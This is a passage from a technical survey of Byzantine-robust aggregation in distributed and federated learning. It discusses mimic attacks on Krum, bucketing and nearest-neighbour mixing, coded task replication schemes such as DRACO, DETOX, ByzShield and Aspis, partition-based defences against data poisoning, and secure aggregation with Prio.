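An attacker can exploit this weakness without inventing any data. In the *mimic attack*, every corrupted site copies the report of one honest site. The coordinator can't reject the copies for their content, because it matches an honest report. Exact copies might look suspicious, since two honest sites rarely compute the same gradient from their mini-batches, but small random changes would disguise them.

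The attackers choose their target during roughly the first pass through the data. They find the direction in which the honest reports differ most, then pick the site that lies furthest along it. Karimireddy and colleagues tested the attack with 25 sites, five of them corrupted, on data with equal numbers of each digit.

| Rule | Accuracy, same mixture at every site | Accuracy, images split by label |
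|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 93.2% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 90.4% | 37.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 90.8% | 64.3% |
| Geometric median | 92.9% | 78.9% |
| Centred clipping | 93.2% | 91.5% |

Krum does worst because it selects the report with the closest neighbours. With 25 sites and an allowance of five, each report's score is the sum of its squared distances to its 18 nearest neighbours. If the squared distance between any two honest reports is 1, an ordinary honest site scores 18. The copied site has five neighbours at distance zero, so it scores 13, and Krum chooses its report or a copy in every round. Under the plain mean, the copied site counts for 24% of the result instead of 5%, but each of the other honest sites still counts for 4%.

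Centred clipping resists the attack well, but the coordinator has to set the clipping radius without knowing how much the honest reports vary. Karimireddy and colleagues found that a simple formula for the radius worked in most of their tests, and they left finding a self-adjusting rule as an open problem.

### Averaging in random buckets

Their repair, *bucketing*, adds two steps before any existing rule:

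1. The coordinator shuffles the reports.
2. It divides them into buckets of *s* reports and averages each bucket.
3. It applies the robust rule to the averages.

In the example with loops, pairing the ten reports gives five averages. In 20 out of 21 shuffles, at least three of the pairs include a site with loops, and the median of the averages is −0.5. Otherwise, the median is 0. The true mean is −0.4, so the coordinator now moves the parameter in the right direction in nearly every round. It reshuffles each round so the rule does not ignore the same sites throughout training.

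With buckets of *s* reports, the squared distance between two honest bucket averages is, on average, 1/*s* of that between two honest reports. But each corrupted site can spoil a whole bucket, so the corrupted share can grow by a factor of *s*. With 25 sites, five of them corrupted, pairing gives 13 buckets (one with a single report), and at most five are spoiled. Buckets of three give nine averages. If the five corrupted sites all land in different buckets, which happens in about 36% of shuffles, they spoil five of the nine averages and the median fails. With buckets of five, all five averages can be spoiled.

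The coordinator should therefore choose the largest *s* that keeps the share of false buckets within the rule's limit. For a median at 20% corruption, the largest *s* is two. The proof for Krum requires fewer than a quarter of the buckets to be false, so at 20% corruption even buckets of two are too large.

Pairing still helped in the tests. Without attackers, it raised the coordinate-wise median from 80.4% to 95.6% and the geometric median from 82.6% to 97.3%. Under the mimic attack, the geometric median rose to 91.2% and the coordinate-wise median to 78.6%, but Krum reached only 53.2%.

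### Averaging each report with its neighbours

The guarantee for bucketing holds only on average over the shuffles, and an unlucky shuffle can let attackers through. *Fixing by Mixing* presents *nearest-neighbour mixing*, which involves no chance. With *n* sites and an allowance of *f* corrupted ones, it works as follows:

1. For each report, the coordinator finds the *n* − *f* closest reports, counting the report itself.
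2. It replaces the report with their average.
3. It applies a robust rule to the *n* averages.

In the first section's example of widely spread reports, seven honest sites report 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 6 and 7, and three false reports of 50 move the median from 5 to 6. With an allowance of three, the coordinator averages each report with its six nearest neighbours. Every honest report's nearest neighbours are the other honest reports, so all seven become 5. Each report of 50 becomes 24.9, the average of the three false reports and the four highest honest ones, and the median is then 5.

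Mixing can also make a particular result worse. If the corrupted sites report 7.1, their reports are among the nearest neighbours of the honest reports of 6 and 7. Six of the ten averages are then 6.47 and the other four are 5, so the median is 6.47, compared with 6 without mixing.

The guarantee therefore has to cover two effects. Mixing brings the honest reports closer together, but it can also move their average away from the true one. *Fixing by Mixing* proves that the remaining spread and the squared shift together are at most

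8*f*/(*n* − *f*)

times the original spread, where spread is the average squared distance from the honest mean. For 100 sites with five corrupted, this factor is 0.42. With 20 corrupted it is 2, so the bound no longer guarantees any improvement. For Krum, mixing reduces the guaranteed squared error from about 6.1 to 0.57 times the honest spread with one corrupted site in 100, but slightly raises it with ten.

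Mixing helped much more in practice than these constants suggest. The main experiment used 17 sites, four of them corrupted, and divided the data so unevenly that most sites had only a few of the digits. The table shows each method's accuracy under the worst of five attacks, averaged over five runs. Without attackers, the plain mean reached 98.0%.

| Rule | Alone | After bucketing | After mixing |
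|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

Mixing lowered the geometric median's result against Baruch and colleagues' attack from 92.0% to 81.3%, but without mixing the geometric median did much worse against two other attacks. Bucketing lowered the geometric median's worst result. If each bucket held two sites, four corrupted sites could spoil four of the nine averages, close to half.

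Mixing also improves the trimmed mean more than theory predicts. The trimmed mean's guarantee already has the best possible order without mixing, and *Fixing by Mixing* suggests that an average-case analysis might explain the difference. Mixing takes more computation than bucketing because the coordinator must compare every pair of reports, but Krum requires this too.

### Measuring how much sites differ

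Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, asked how much corruption any method can withstand when honest sites differ. They use a condition called *(G,B)-gradient dissimilarity*. Let *g*ᵢ be the gradient of honest site *i*, *ḡ* the average of all honest gradients and *h* the number of honest sites. At every setting of the model's parameters, the condition requires

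(1/*h*) Σ ‖*g*ᵢ − *ḡ*‖² ≤ *G*² + *B*²‖*ḡ*‖².

The left side is the spread of the honest gradients. At the best shared model, the average gradient is zero, so *G*² limits the spread there. Away from that model, *B*² limits how much the spread can grow as the average gradient gets longer.

Earlier theory usually set *B* to zero, which rules out even simple tasks. Take two honest sites that fit a model with one parameter, *θ*. One has the gradient *θ*, and the other has no relevant data, so its gradient is always zero. The average gradient is *θ*/2 and the spread is *θ*²/4. With *B* = 0, no fixed *G* works, because the spread grows without limit as *θ* grows. But the spread equals the square of the average gradient, so the condition holds with *G* = 0 and *B* = 1.

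Allouah and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a limited error unless the corrupted fraction is below

1/(2 + *B*²).

For *B* = 0 this is the familiar one half. It falls to a third for *B*² = 1 and a tenth for *B*² = 8. Below the limit, there are still bowl-shaped loss functions for which any method's final loss exceeds the best possible by at least

(*G*²/8*μ*) × *f*/(*n* − (2 + *B*²)*f*),

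where *μ* measures how steeply the average honest loss curves. With 100 sites and ten corrupted, the second factor is 0.125 for *B* = 0, 0.25 for *B*² = 4 and 1 for *B*² = 7. At *B*² = 8 the denominator is zero, and the error can be arbitrarily large.

They also prove a matching upper bound. Gradient descent achieves an error of the same order, up to the same breakdown point, if the coordinator uses the best aggregation rule that theory allows. No known rule is quite that good. Mixing followed by the trimmed mean, Krum or the geometric median achieves the same order of error but is guaranteed to withstand fewer corrupted sites.

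Corruption can also slow training. For the ideal rule with ten corrupted sites out of 100 and *B*² = 4, the upper bound on the number of rounds is about twice as high as with *B* = 0. Allouah and colleagues leave open whether this delay is avoidable.

### Two worlds with the same reports

The lower limit comes from a disagreement that the coordinator can't settle. Suppose ten of 100 sites have data that favour setting a parameter to *z*, ten have equally strong data that favour 0, and the other 80 have no data about it, so their gradients for it are always zero. In one case, the ten sites that favour 0 are corrupted, and the best model for the 90 honest sites has the parameter at *z*. In the other case, the ten that favour *z* are corrupted, and the best value is 0. The coordinator receives the same reports in both cases, so its answer is off by at least half of *z* in one of them.

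In either world, ten of the 90 honest sites send some gradient *g* and the other 80 send zero. The average over all 90 is *g*/9, and the spread is 8*g*²/81, which is eight times the square of the average. The condition therefore holds with *G* = 0 and *B*² = 8 however large *z* is, so the error can be arbitrarily large. In general, if *f* honest sites have relevant data and *n* − 2*f* do not, the same calculation gives *B*² = (*n* − 2*f*)/*f*. Solving for *f*/*n* gives the breakdown point, 1/(2 + *B*²).

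The full proof gives the undecided sites a slight preference for 0. With this preference, the proof also covers the case below the breakdown point, where it limits how far apart the two answers can be and yields the error bound.

In this construction, the attackers match only the honest sites that have evidence on the disputed question. The other 80 honest sites don't help because they have no evidence on it. Similarly, if only one site in a network has images of sevens, one corrupted site may be enough to cast doubt on what a seven looks like. Trusted reference data could settle the question if it included sevens.

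Allouah and colleagues tested a simple linear classifier with ten honest sites, each of which held examples of one digit, and one to nine corrupted sites that reversed their gradients. Mixing combined with Krum, the trimmed mean or either kind of median consistently failed once more than a quarter of the sites were corrupted. A quarter is the theoretical limit if *B*² = 2, but the test doesn't show that *B*² is 2, because known rules may fail below the limit.

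Large models may avoid part of the problem. If one model can fit the data at every honest site, all honest gradients shrink to zero at the same point and *G* is zero. Any report of a large gradient then stands out. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can reach the exact optimum in this case if *B*² is less than 1/(60*cδ*), where *δ* is the corrupted fraction and *c* is a constant that depends on the aggregation rule. Even if *c* is 1, 10% corruption requires *B*² to be below 0.17. They found that *B*² was smaller for larger networks, which makes this condition easier to meet.

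### The price of caution

Protecting against corrupted sites reduces accuracy even when every site is honest. Suppose seven of ten sites report 0 and three report 1. If the coordinator allows for three corrupted sites, it must consider that the three reports of 1 may be false. The honest spread would then be zero, so a rule whose error is limited by that spread must return 0. But if all ten sites are honest, the correct mean is 0.3. The squared error is then 0.09 and the spread is 0.21, which gives the ratio of 0.43 from the first section.

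Chen and colleagues (2025), who proved the general bound in that section, cite Yang and others (2025) for the case without attackers. For 100 honest sites, the trimmed mean's squared error is at most 0.11 times the honest spread with an allowance of ten, and at most 0.43 times with an allowance of 30. The bound is 0.96 times the spread for the coordinate-wise median and 1 times for the geometric median. Neither median has an allowance that the coordinator could lower when it expects little corruption.

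Mixing has the same drawback in the example with loops. The true mean is −0.4. Mixing followed by the median gives −0.33 when it allows for one corrupted site. When it allows for three, it gives −0.14, because each site that reports 0 averages its report with fewer of the sites that report −1.

The allowed error is a multiple of the spread among honest sites' reports, so it depends on how much their data differ. If all sites have plenty of data from the same distribution, the spread is close to zero, and even a large multiple of it is small. If each site has examples of only some digits, the spread stays large however much data the sites collect. Chen and colleagues show that the allowed error affects the result of training as well as a single aggregation step.

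Setting the allowance too low can do far more damage, as we saw with the trimmed mean in the first section. Chen and colleagues therefore advise keeping the allowance as close to the true number as possible without going below it. They don't assume the coordinator knows that number.

As long as the number of corrupted sites does not exceed the allowance, Krum after mixing comes within a constant factor of 84 of the best possible guarantee. With 100 sites, ten corrupted and an allowance of 20, no rule can guarantee a ratio below 0.29, and the proven upper limit for Krum after mixing is 24. The result establishes how the error grows with the allowance, but not how large the error will be.

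### A separate model for each site

All these methods produce one model for everyone. If the sites differ a great deal, the best shared model may suit none of them. At the other extreme, each site trains alone, so other sites' corruption can't affect it, but it gains nothing from their data. A site whose images are all sevens could learn to answer "seven" every time, which would be perfect for its own images but no use to other sites.

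Between these extremes, each site can have its own model and still borrow information from similar sites. Tian, Li and Avella Medina (2026), in *Contaminated Multi-task Learning with Heterogeneity*, study how accurate such models can be when some sites' data are corrupted. They start with a simple task in which every site estimates the averages of *d* quantities from bell-shaped data. Suppose *n* sites have *m* examples each, a fraction *α* of the sites is corrupted, and every honest site's true averages lie within a distance *h* of a common centre. An earlier result that they cite puts the smallest possible error for the worst-served honest site at the order of

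√(*d*/(*mn*)) + min(*h*, √(*d*/*m*)) + *α*/√*m*,

without constants and logarithms.

The first term is the error if all sites were honest and identical and could pool their data. The second is the error added by differences between sites, which never exceeds √(*d*/*m*), the error of a site learning alone. The third is the error added by corruption.

For example, suppose 10% of 10,000 sites are corrupted, and each site has 10,000 examples from which to estimate 10,000 quantities. A site that learns alone has an error of about 1. If *h* is 0.05, the three terms are 0.01, 0.05 and 0.001, so cooperation reduces the error to about 0.06. If *h* is 2, the second term is 1, so cooperation is no better than learning alone.

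A popular method gives each site its own estimate but adds a penalty proportional to the estimate's distance from a shared centre. The estimates for similar sites settle at the centre, while unusual sites keep their own values. Because the penalty grows only in proportion to distance, a corrupted site far away has limited influence on the centre, much as with the geometric median. But the proven damage from corruption is *α*√(*d*/*m*). In the example, this is 0.1 instead of 0.001, which raises the total error from about 0.06 to 0.16.

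Tian and colleagues prove that better tuning can't remove this extra factor of √*d*. In the worst case, the factor also affects several broader families of penalties, as well as methods that score each site and exclude those that look unusual. Small errors in many quantities can together do a lot of damage, as in Baruch and colleagues' attack.

Tian and colleagues' method filters the sites' gradients jointly instead of judging each site by its distance from the centre. It estimates a shared model and a separate model for each site, and it comes within logarithmic factors of the lower bounds in many settings. The proof requires a loss that is bowl-shaped near each solution and gradients that are rarely extreme, so it doesn't cover neural networks in general. The proof also assumes that the corruption is in the data and fixed before training begins, although they say the method can also be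 used when sites send false gradients in each round.

Another option is to group similar sites and train one model per group. This reduces the differences that a robust rule must tolerate, but it also leaves fewer honest sites in each group to outvote an attacker. Suppose 100 honest sites form ten groups of ten. Ten corrupted sites are only 9% of the total, but if they all imitate the same group, they make up half of its members, and no aggregation rule can protect that group's model.

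## Copied tasks and an attacker who chooses which machines to corrupt

A coordinator that owns the training data can remove the differences between honest reports by giving several machines the same task, such as computing the gradient on the same images. Honest machines then return the same vector, apart from tiny rounding differences that the coordinator can ignore, so when two reports on a task differ, at least one of them is false. Copying tasks requires extra computation. It also means that which machines the attacker controls matters, as well as how many.

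### Exact recovery

*DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) copies tasks to train exactly the model that honest machines would have produced. If at most *s* machines are corrupted, the coordinator forms groups of 2*s* + 1 and gives every machine in a group the same task. Even if all the corrupted machines are in one group, honest machines outnumber them there, so the most common answer in every group is correct. The coordinator adds up these answers to get the true gradient. The guarantee doesn't depend on the noise in the gradients or the shape of the loss, and any proof that training works without attackers still applies.

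Chen and colleagues prove that this guarantee requires at least 2*s* + 1 copies, however the machines encode their reports. With only 2*s* copies, half of the answers could be false, and the coordinator couldn't tell which half. Their second scheme uses the same number of copies but has no separate groups. The tasks form a circle, and each machine takes 2*s* + 1 neighbouring ones and sends a single weighted sum of their gradients. The weights let the coordinator locate the false sums and reconstruct the total from the others.

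With 15 machines and six corrupted, each task needs 13 copies. With seven corrupted it needs 15, so every machine does all the work. Still, exact recovery can be faster than a robust rule. In a test on a 152-layer network with 45 machines, five of them corrupted, a round took about 68 seconds with DRACO, 30 with the plain mean and 254 with the geometric median. DRACO's machines spent 21 seconds computing gradients instead of two, but computing the geometric median took 212 seconds.

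### Votes in groups of three

Rajput, Charles and colleagues (2019), in *DETOX*, gave up exact recovery to reduce the number of copies. Their coordinator works in three steps:

1. Before training, it divides the machines at random into small groups, for example of three. The groups then stay the same.
2. In each round, all machines in a group compute the same gradient, and the coordinator takes the majority answer as the group's vote. If there is no majority, the vote is zero.
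3. It combines the votes with a robust rule, for example by averaging them in batches and taking the median of the averages.

A single corrupted machine in a group of three has no effect, so the attacker controls a group's vote only where two corrupted machines share the group. In tests on CIFAR-10 with 45 machines, five of them corrupted and using Baruch and colleagues' attack, the coordinate-wise median reached 43.7% accuracy on its own and 86.2% when applied after the group votes. MultiKrum's accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.3%.

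The analysis relies on chance only to calculate how many groups have a corrupted majority. Rajput and colleagues treat the set of corrupted machines as fixed and divide the machines into groups at random. For groups larger than three, their proof also requires fewer than one machine in 40 to be corrupted, a limit that comes from generous rounding. With 1,000 machines, ten of them corrupted, and groups of five, their bound on the average number of groups with a corrupted majority is 0.63, while the exact figure is 0.0014.

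### Six corrupted machines out of fifteen

Suppose 15 machines form five groups of three, and six machines are corrupted. There are 455 ways to choose three machines out of 15. In 20 of them all three are corrupted, and in 15 × 9 = 135 two are corrupted and one is honest. The probability that a given group has a corrupted majority is therefore

(20 + 135)/455 = 0.341,

and the expected number of such groups is 5 × 0.341, or 1.7. The median of the five votes is then usually safe.

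An attacker who knows the groups and can choose which machines to corrupt takes over two machines in each of three groups. The attacker then controls three of the five votes and can make the median any value. If the six corrupted machines were chosen at random, this would happen in only 5.4% of cases (270 of the 5,005 possible placements).

Without copying, the same attacker would control six of the 15 reports, and the median would still be reliable. Grouping raises the attacker's share from 40% to 60%, which is a majority. In general, an attacker needs only two machines to control a group of three, so by choosing well it can multiply its share by up to 1.5. Groups of three are therefore safe against any choice of machines as long as fewer than a third are corrupted. Above that, they are safe only if the attacker is unlucky or uninformed.

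### Overlapping assignments

In DETOX, two corrupted machines in the same group share all their work. *ByzShield* (Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy, 2020) arranges the copies so that any two machines share very little. For 15 machines, it splits each round's images into 25 tasks and lays them out on a five-by-five grid. The machines form three sets of five. Within a set, each machine takes the five tasks along one line, and the five lines are parallel, so the set covers the grid once. The slope of the lines differs from set to set, and the lines wrap around at the edges. Mathematicians call this pattern a set of orthogonal Latin squares. Two machines share no tasks if they are in the same set and exactly one if they are in different sets.

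Each task has three copies, as in DETOX, and the coordinator takes a majority vote on each task before taking the median of the 25 results. Two corrupted machines can win the vote on at most one task, or 4% of the total, whereas in DETOX they can win a whole group, or 20%. With six machines to corrupt, the attacker does best by choosing two from each set. These six form 12 pairs from different sets, and each pair wins one task, so the attacker controls 12 of the 25 results.

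Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy measure a design by the largest share of tasks that any choice of corrupted machines can win. They find this share by trying every choice for small clusters, and for larger ones they derive a bound from how the machines' tasks overlap. For example, if six corrupted machines hold 30 copies, the bound guarantees that these cover at least 16.7 different tasks, so at most 30 − 16.7 = 13.3 copies repeat a task. Since the attacker needs a second copy to win a task, it can win at most 13.3 tasks.

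The table compares the worst cases for 15 machines. The last column is for Aspis, a later design by the same group.

| Corrupted machines | No copying | DETOX | ByzShield | Aspis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 20% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 12% | 2.2% |
| 4 | 27% | 40% | 20% | 6.2% |
| 5 | 33% | 40% | 32% | 13.2% |
| 6 | 40% | 60% | 48% | 24.2% |
| 7 | 47% | 60% | 56% | 40.0% |

ByzShield always does better than DETOX here, but when six or more machines are corrupted, it does worse than not copying tasks. Careful overlap helps most when few machines are corrupted.

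Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy ran training tests on CIFAR-10 with 25 machines and five copies of each task, and always let the attacker corrupt the machines that would do the most damage. Under Baruch and colleagues' attack with three or five corrupted machines, ByzShield's accuracy was at least 20% higher on average than that of the median alone or of DETOX. When nine corrupted machines only reversed their gradients, the attacker controlled the results of three of DETOX's five groups, and the model did no better than guessing. The attacker controlled the results of 36% of ByzShield's tasks, but the model still trained fairly well. MultiKrum without copying did better than ByzShield in this test. Full training under Baruch and colleagues' attack took 3.1 hours with the plain median, 4 with DETOX and 10.8 with ByzShield, whose machines each send five gradients per round instead of one.

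### Catching machines that disagree

Copied tasks can also expose corrupted machines. *Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training* (Konstantinidis, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy, 2022) describes a design called Aspis, which gives every possible group of three machines its own task, making 455 tasks for 15 machines. Every pair of machines shares the same number of tasks, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing particular machines.

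The coordinator links two machines if they agree on every task they share. With six corrupted machines, the nine honest ones are all linked to each other. A corrupted machine that lies on all its tasks disagrees with all nine and exposes itself. To stay hidden, a corrupted machine can disagree with at most six others. In the best attack, all six corrupted machines lie only on tasks that they share with the same six honest machines, and agree with the other three. The nine honest machines then all agree with each other, and so do the six corrupted machines and the remaining three honest ones. The coordinator can't tell which group of nine is honest, so it falls back on majority votes and the median. But staying hidden limits the attacker to 110 of the 455 tasks, or 24.2%.

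The number of images per round must be a multiple of 455, and very large rounds can make training less effective. Aspis also took up to five times as long as other methods for the same number of passes through the data.

A second version, Aspis+, needs only 35 tasks for 15 machines. Every pair shares exactly one task, and the coordinator reshuffles the machines' roles in each round. If two corrupted machines return false results only on the task they share, they outvote the honest third machine. That third machine is probably different after each reshuffle. Once the two have contradicted three honest machines, the coordinator can identify them as corrupted, because at most two machines would contradict an honest one. In tests with up to nine corrupted machines out of 25, the coordinator found all of them within five rounds.

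In those tests, the corrupted set was chosen at random and stayed the same for 50 rounds. An attacker who moved to new machines every two rounds could avoid detection. Konstantinidis and colleagues recommend Aspis+ mainly for clusters with faulty rather than hostile machines.

Later work develops both ideas. *Coded Robust Aggregation for Distributed Learning under Byzantine Attacks* (2025) describes schemes in which overlapping tasks let the coordinator identify every corrupted machine and recover the exact gradient. *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Training* (2026) assigns overlapping tasks using a new random permutation each round. *Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Computation via Task Replication and Local Computations* (2025) combines copying with local computation. If the coordinator can compute disputed tasks itself, it needs only *s* + 1 copies of each task,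 because at least one copy then comes from an honest machine and any false result causes a disagreement. DRACO's lower bound of 2*s* + 1 doesn't apply because it assumes that the coordinator computes no gradients.

### Bad points in blocks of data

Statisticians use a method similar to bucketing when individual data points may be bad. To compute the *median-of-means*, they divide the data into blocks, average each block and take the median of the averages.

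One bad point is enough to spoil a block. *Adaptive Robust Estimator for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an attacker can therefore spoil half of *k* blocks with about *k*/2 points. Suppose 1,000 points form 20 blocks of 50. Ten bad points, 1% of the data, spoil half the blocks if each is in a different block. If the ten points fall at random, they spoil about eight blocks on average and all land in different blocks only 7% of the time.

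*Generalization Bounds in the Presence of Outliers* (2020) recommends using more than twice as many blocks as there are bad points, so that the coordinator doesn't have to rely on luck. *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (2025) uses the same condition to limit the damage. With 20 blocks and five bad points, the result lies between the fifth and fifteenth smallest of the block averages that the clean data would have given, even if the attacker knows which points are in each block.

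Alternatively, the coordinator can draw the blocks after the attacker has placed the bad points. *K-bMOM* (2020) draws many random blocks that may overlap, and requires only that each block be clean with probability above one half. If 1% of the points are bad, a block of 50 is clean with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or 0.605. With 1,000 such blocks, the chance that half or more contain a bad point is less than one in a billion, wherever the bad points are in the data. The largest safe block has 68 points, compared with 49 if the attacker knows the blocks, so protecting against an informed attacker requires only a modest reduction in block size here.

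The number of corrupted machines needed to control most groups depends on how each group combines its reports. In bucketing, if the coordinator averages the reports of 15 machines in groups of three, three corrupted machines can spoil three of the five averages. The attacker needs six machines with copied tasks and majority votes, and seven with ByzShield's overlapping tasks. To control a plain median of all 15 reports, it needs eight.

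### One vote for each poisoned sample

The attacker may also insert false examples into the training data. Copying tasks doesn't help against this, because every honest machine computes the same misleading gradient. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) protects a classifier by splitting the data instead. A *hash function*, a fixed formula that turns each labelled example into a number, assigns every example to one of *k* parts. The coordinator trains a separate model on each part, and the models vote on each new image.

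The hash depends only on the example itself, so adding a false example changes only the part that receives it. The other *k* − 1 models train on the same data as before. If the training procedure always gives the same model for the same data, their votes also stay the same, so one false example can change at most one vote. If the coordinator instead assigned examples by their position in a list, inserting one at the top would shift every other example and could change more than one vote.

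Suppose 50 models vote on an image, 32 for "cat" and 18 for "dog". In the worst case, each false example turns one vote for "cat" into a vote for "dog". Six false examples leave "cat" ahead by 26 to 24, so the answer can't change, but seven could produce a tie. Deleting an example also changes at most one vote, and altering one counts as a deletion and an insertion.

The calculation assumes that the attacker may know the hash function and design each false example to reach a different model, so the guarantee doesn't depend on secrecy or chance. *Bagging* instead trains each model on a random subset of the data. One false example can enter several subsets, and *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the resulting bounds are only probabilistic. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*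 (2022) also uses each example in several models, but in a fixed pattern, and obtains stronger guarantees than the original method.

Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answers for at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted images on MNIST, but only nine on CIFAR-10. Each model sees only a small part of the data, which is a bigger handicap on a harder task. The guarantee is only that the false examples didn't change the answer, which may still be wrong. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, splitting and voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence when combined with a model that learns from as few examples as possible.

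### When a random draw protects

Random groups protect the coordinator only if the attacker must choose its machines before it learns the groups. DETOX draws the groups once, which is adequate against faulty hardware because faults don't depend on the grouping. If an attacker can take over more machines during training, the groups must stay secret throughout. That is difficult because the coordinator must send every machine its task. When two corrupted machines receive the same images, the attacker learns that they share a group, and it can give up machines that have no corrupted partner and try others.

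Redrawing the groups every round makes knowledge of them useless to the attacker if taking over a machine takes longer than a round. The attacker must then choose its six machines before each draw, and it wins three of the five groups in 5.4% of rounds. Over 1,000 rounds, it still controls the median in about 54. Repeated draws therefore make some bad rounds almost certain, whereas a single fixed draw has a 5.4% chance of ruining the whole training run. The coordinator also needs to limit the damage in any one round, for example with centred clipping.

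If the attacker can switch which machines it corrupts after the tasks have gone out in a round, assigning tasks at random doesn't help. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy assume this attacker, so they count the worst case over all choices of machines. DRACO and deep partition aggregation are safe against it because their guarantees also cover the worst case.

### Why private data rule out copying

Copying a task requires copying its data, so a second hospital can't recompute the first one's gradient without patient records that the rules forbid it to see. Rajput and colleagues say that DETOX requires the coordinator to own the data, and they leave a federated learning version to future work. Konstantinidis and colleagues say that neither their methods nor the ones they compare them with apply to federated learning.

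Without copies, a disagreement no longer proves that anyone lied, because honest hospitals' data differ. Even if hospitals could share some records, copying would only confirm that a site had computed its gradient correctly from those records, not that the records were true.

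## Adding up reports that the coordinator cannot read

A report can reveal much of the data behind it, even when the raw data stays at the site. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) cites research in which attackers reconstructed training data from the gradients that sites submitted. Many systems therefore use *secure aggregation*, which lets the coordinator learn the sum of the reports but not the individual reports. This conflicts with most of the defences described so far, because the median, the trimmed mean and Krum all need to compare individual reports.

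In the most common form, every pair of sites agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One site adds the mask to its report and the other subtracts it. Suppose sites A, B and C hold 4, 5 and 6, and their masks are 83 for A and B, 27 for A and C, and 51 for B and C. A sends 4 + 83 + 27 = 114, B sends 5 − 83 + 51 = −27, and C sends 6 − 27 − 51 = −72. The three messages look random, but they add up to 15, the correct total.

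If the ten sites in the first section had used masks, the coordinator would have received only the total, 185. It couldn't have known that three sites reported 50. One site could also have raised the total to five million. In principle, sites can compute a median of hidden reports with general methods of secure computation, but Lycklama and colleagues consider these too resource-intensive for federated learning. Practical systems instead check each hidden report separately and add up the ones that pass.

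### Splitting a report between servers

Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh (2017), in *Prio*, replace the coordinator with two or more servers. Each site splits its report into random-looking pieces called *shares* and sends one to each server. The system works as follows:

1. The site chooses shares that add up to its report and attaches a proof that the report is valid, for instance that it is either 0 or 1.
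2. The servers check the proof together and discard the report if the check fails.
3. Each server adds its share of every valid report to a running total.
4. At the end, the servers publish their totals, which add up to the sum of the valid reports.

All the arithmetic is modulo a prime number, so the servers keep only the remainder after dividing by that prime. With the prime 10,007, a site reporting 1 might pick 6,214 at random as its first share. The second share is then 3,794, because the two add up to 10,008 and leave a remainder of 1. Either share alone could belong to any report, so neither server's share reveals anything about the report.

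Without the proof in step 1, a site could send shares of 5,000 and add 5,000 to a count of yes answers. Neither server could detect this, because each share would still look random.

### Checking a value without seeing it

For a yes/no question, a valid report *x* satisfies *x*(*x* − 1) = 0, since only 0 and 1 make this product zero. Each server can add shares on its own but can't multiply them that way, so the site does the multiplication and the servers test the result at a random point.

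The site draws two straight lines, *f* and *g*, each with its own random value at 0. At 1, *f* equals *x* and *g* equals *x* − 1. Their product is a curve *h*, so *h*(1) equals *x*(*x* − 1). The site sends the servers shares of the two random values and of the curve's coefficients. Each server can use these and its share of *x* to work out its share of both lines at any point. The servers then choose a random point *r*, which the site couldn't have known, and check that *f*(*r*) × *g*(*r*) = *h*(*r*) and that *h*(1) = 0.

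Suppose a site tries to report 5. The true product is 5 × 4 = 20, so the site has to send a false curve with the value 0 at point 1. The false curve can match the true one at only a few points, so the report almost certainly fails the test. By Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh's bound, the site escapes detection with a probability of at most three divided by the prime, which is about 0.03% for 10,007. Their implementation used 87-bit numbers, which makes the probability less than one in 10²⁵. The servers still have to multiply *f*(*r*) by *g*(*r*), and the site supplies shares of another random product for this step. Even if that product is false, the servers catch a false report with almost the same certainty.

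More complicated rules need more multiplications, but the servers still exchange only a few hundred bytes per report. In a test with five servers, Prio ran 5.7 times slower than a system with no privacy, while an older kind of proof made the system 267 times slower. A site needed 26 milliseconds to prepare its answers to 434 true/false survey questions.

Prio needs only one honest server to protect privacy, but every server must be honest for the result to be correct, because a corrupted server can change its total to anything. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh chose not to protect against this because doing so would weaken privacy. With five servers, Prio protects privacy even if four collude. A version that still gave correct results with one faulty server could protect privacy against at most three.

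### A hundred liars among ten thousand

Suppose 10,000 sites answer a yes/no question, 100 of them are corrupted, and 30% of the 9,900 honest sites answer yes. The honest sites contribute 2,970 yes answers. If all the corrupted sites answer no, the result is 29.7%, and if they all answer yes, it is 30.7%. The corrupted sites can move the result by at most one percentage point, which is their share of the sites.

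The range check gives the plain mean a guarantee it lacked in the first section. If a fraction *α* of the sites is corrupted, they can move the mean by at most *α* times the width of the allowed range. This guarantee is strong only if the range is narrow. If the reports are incomes between zero and a million dollars, 1% of the sites can still move the average by 10,000 dollars.

False reports within the accepted range count like any others. *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a survey that accepts heights from 80 to 250 cm. A site can still falsely claim 250 cm, though not 400. If the true average is 170 cm and 1% of the sites claim 250, the average rises by 0.8 cm.

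For a number with few possible values, the servers can get a median from sums alone. Each site sends a list with one entry for each of the 171 whole numbers from 80 to 250, with a 1 for its own height and 0 everywhere else. The site's proof shows that every entry is 0 or 1 and that the entries add up to 1. The sum of all the lists is a bar chart of heights, from which anyone can read the median. With 100 liars among 10,000 sites, the median moves by about half a percentile of the honest heights, usually less than the width of one bar.

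The bar chart reveals more than the median, and the method needs long lists when there are many possible values. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh show that computing the exact median of *n* numbers between 1 and *n* requires a list whose length grows almost in proportion to *n*. For a model with a million parameters and 256 possible values for each, every site would have to send 256 million entries, and the coordinator still couldn't use Krum.

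### Services and standards

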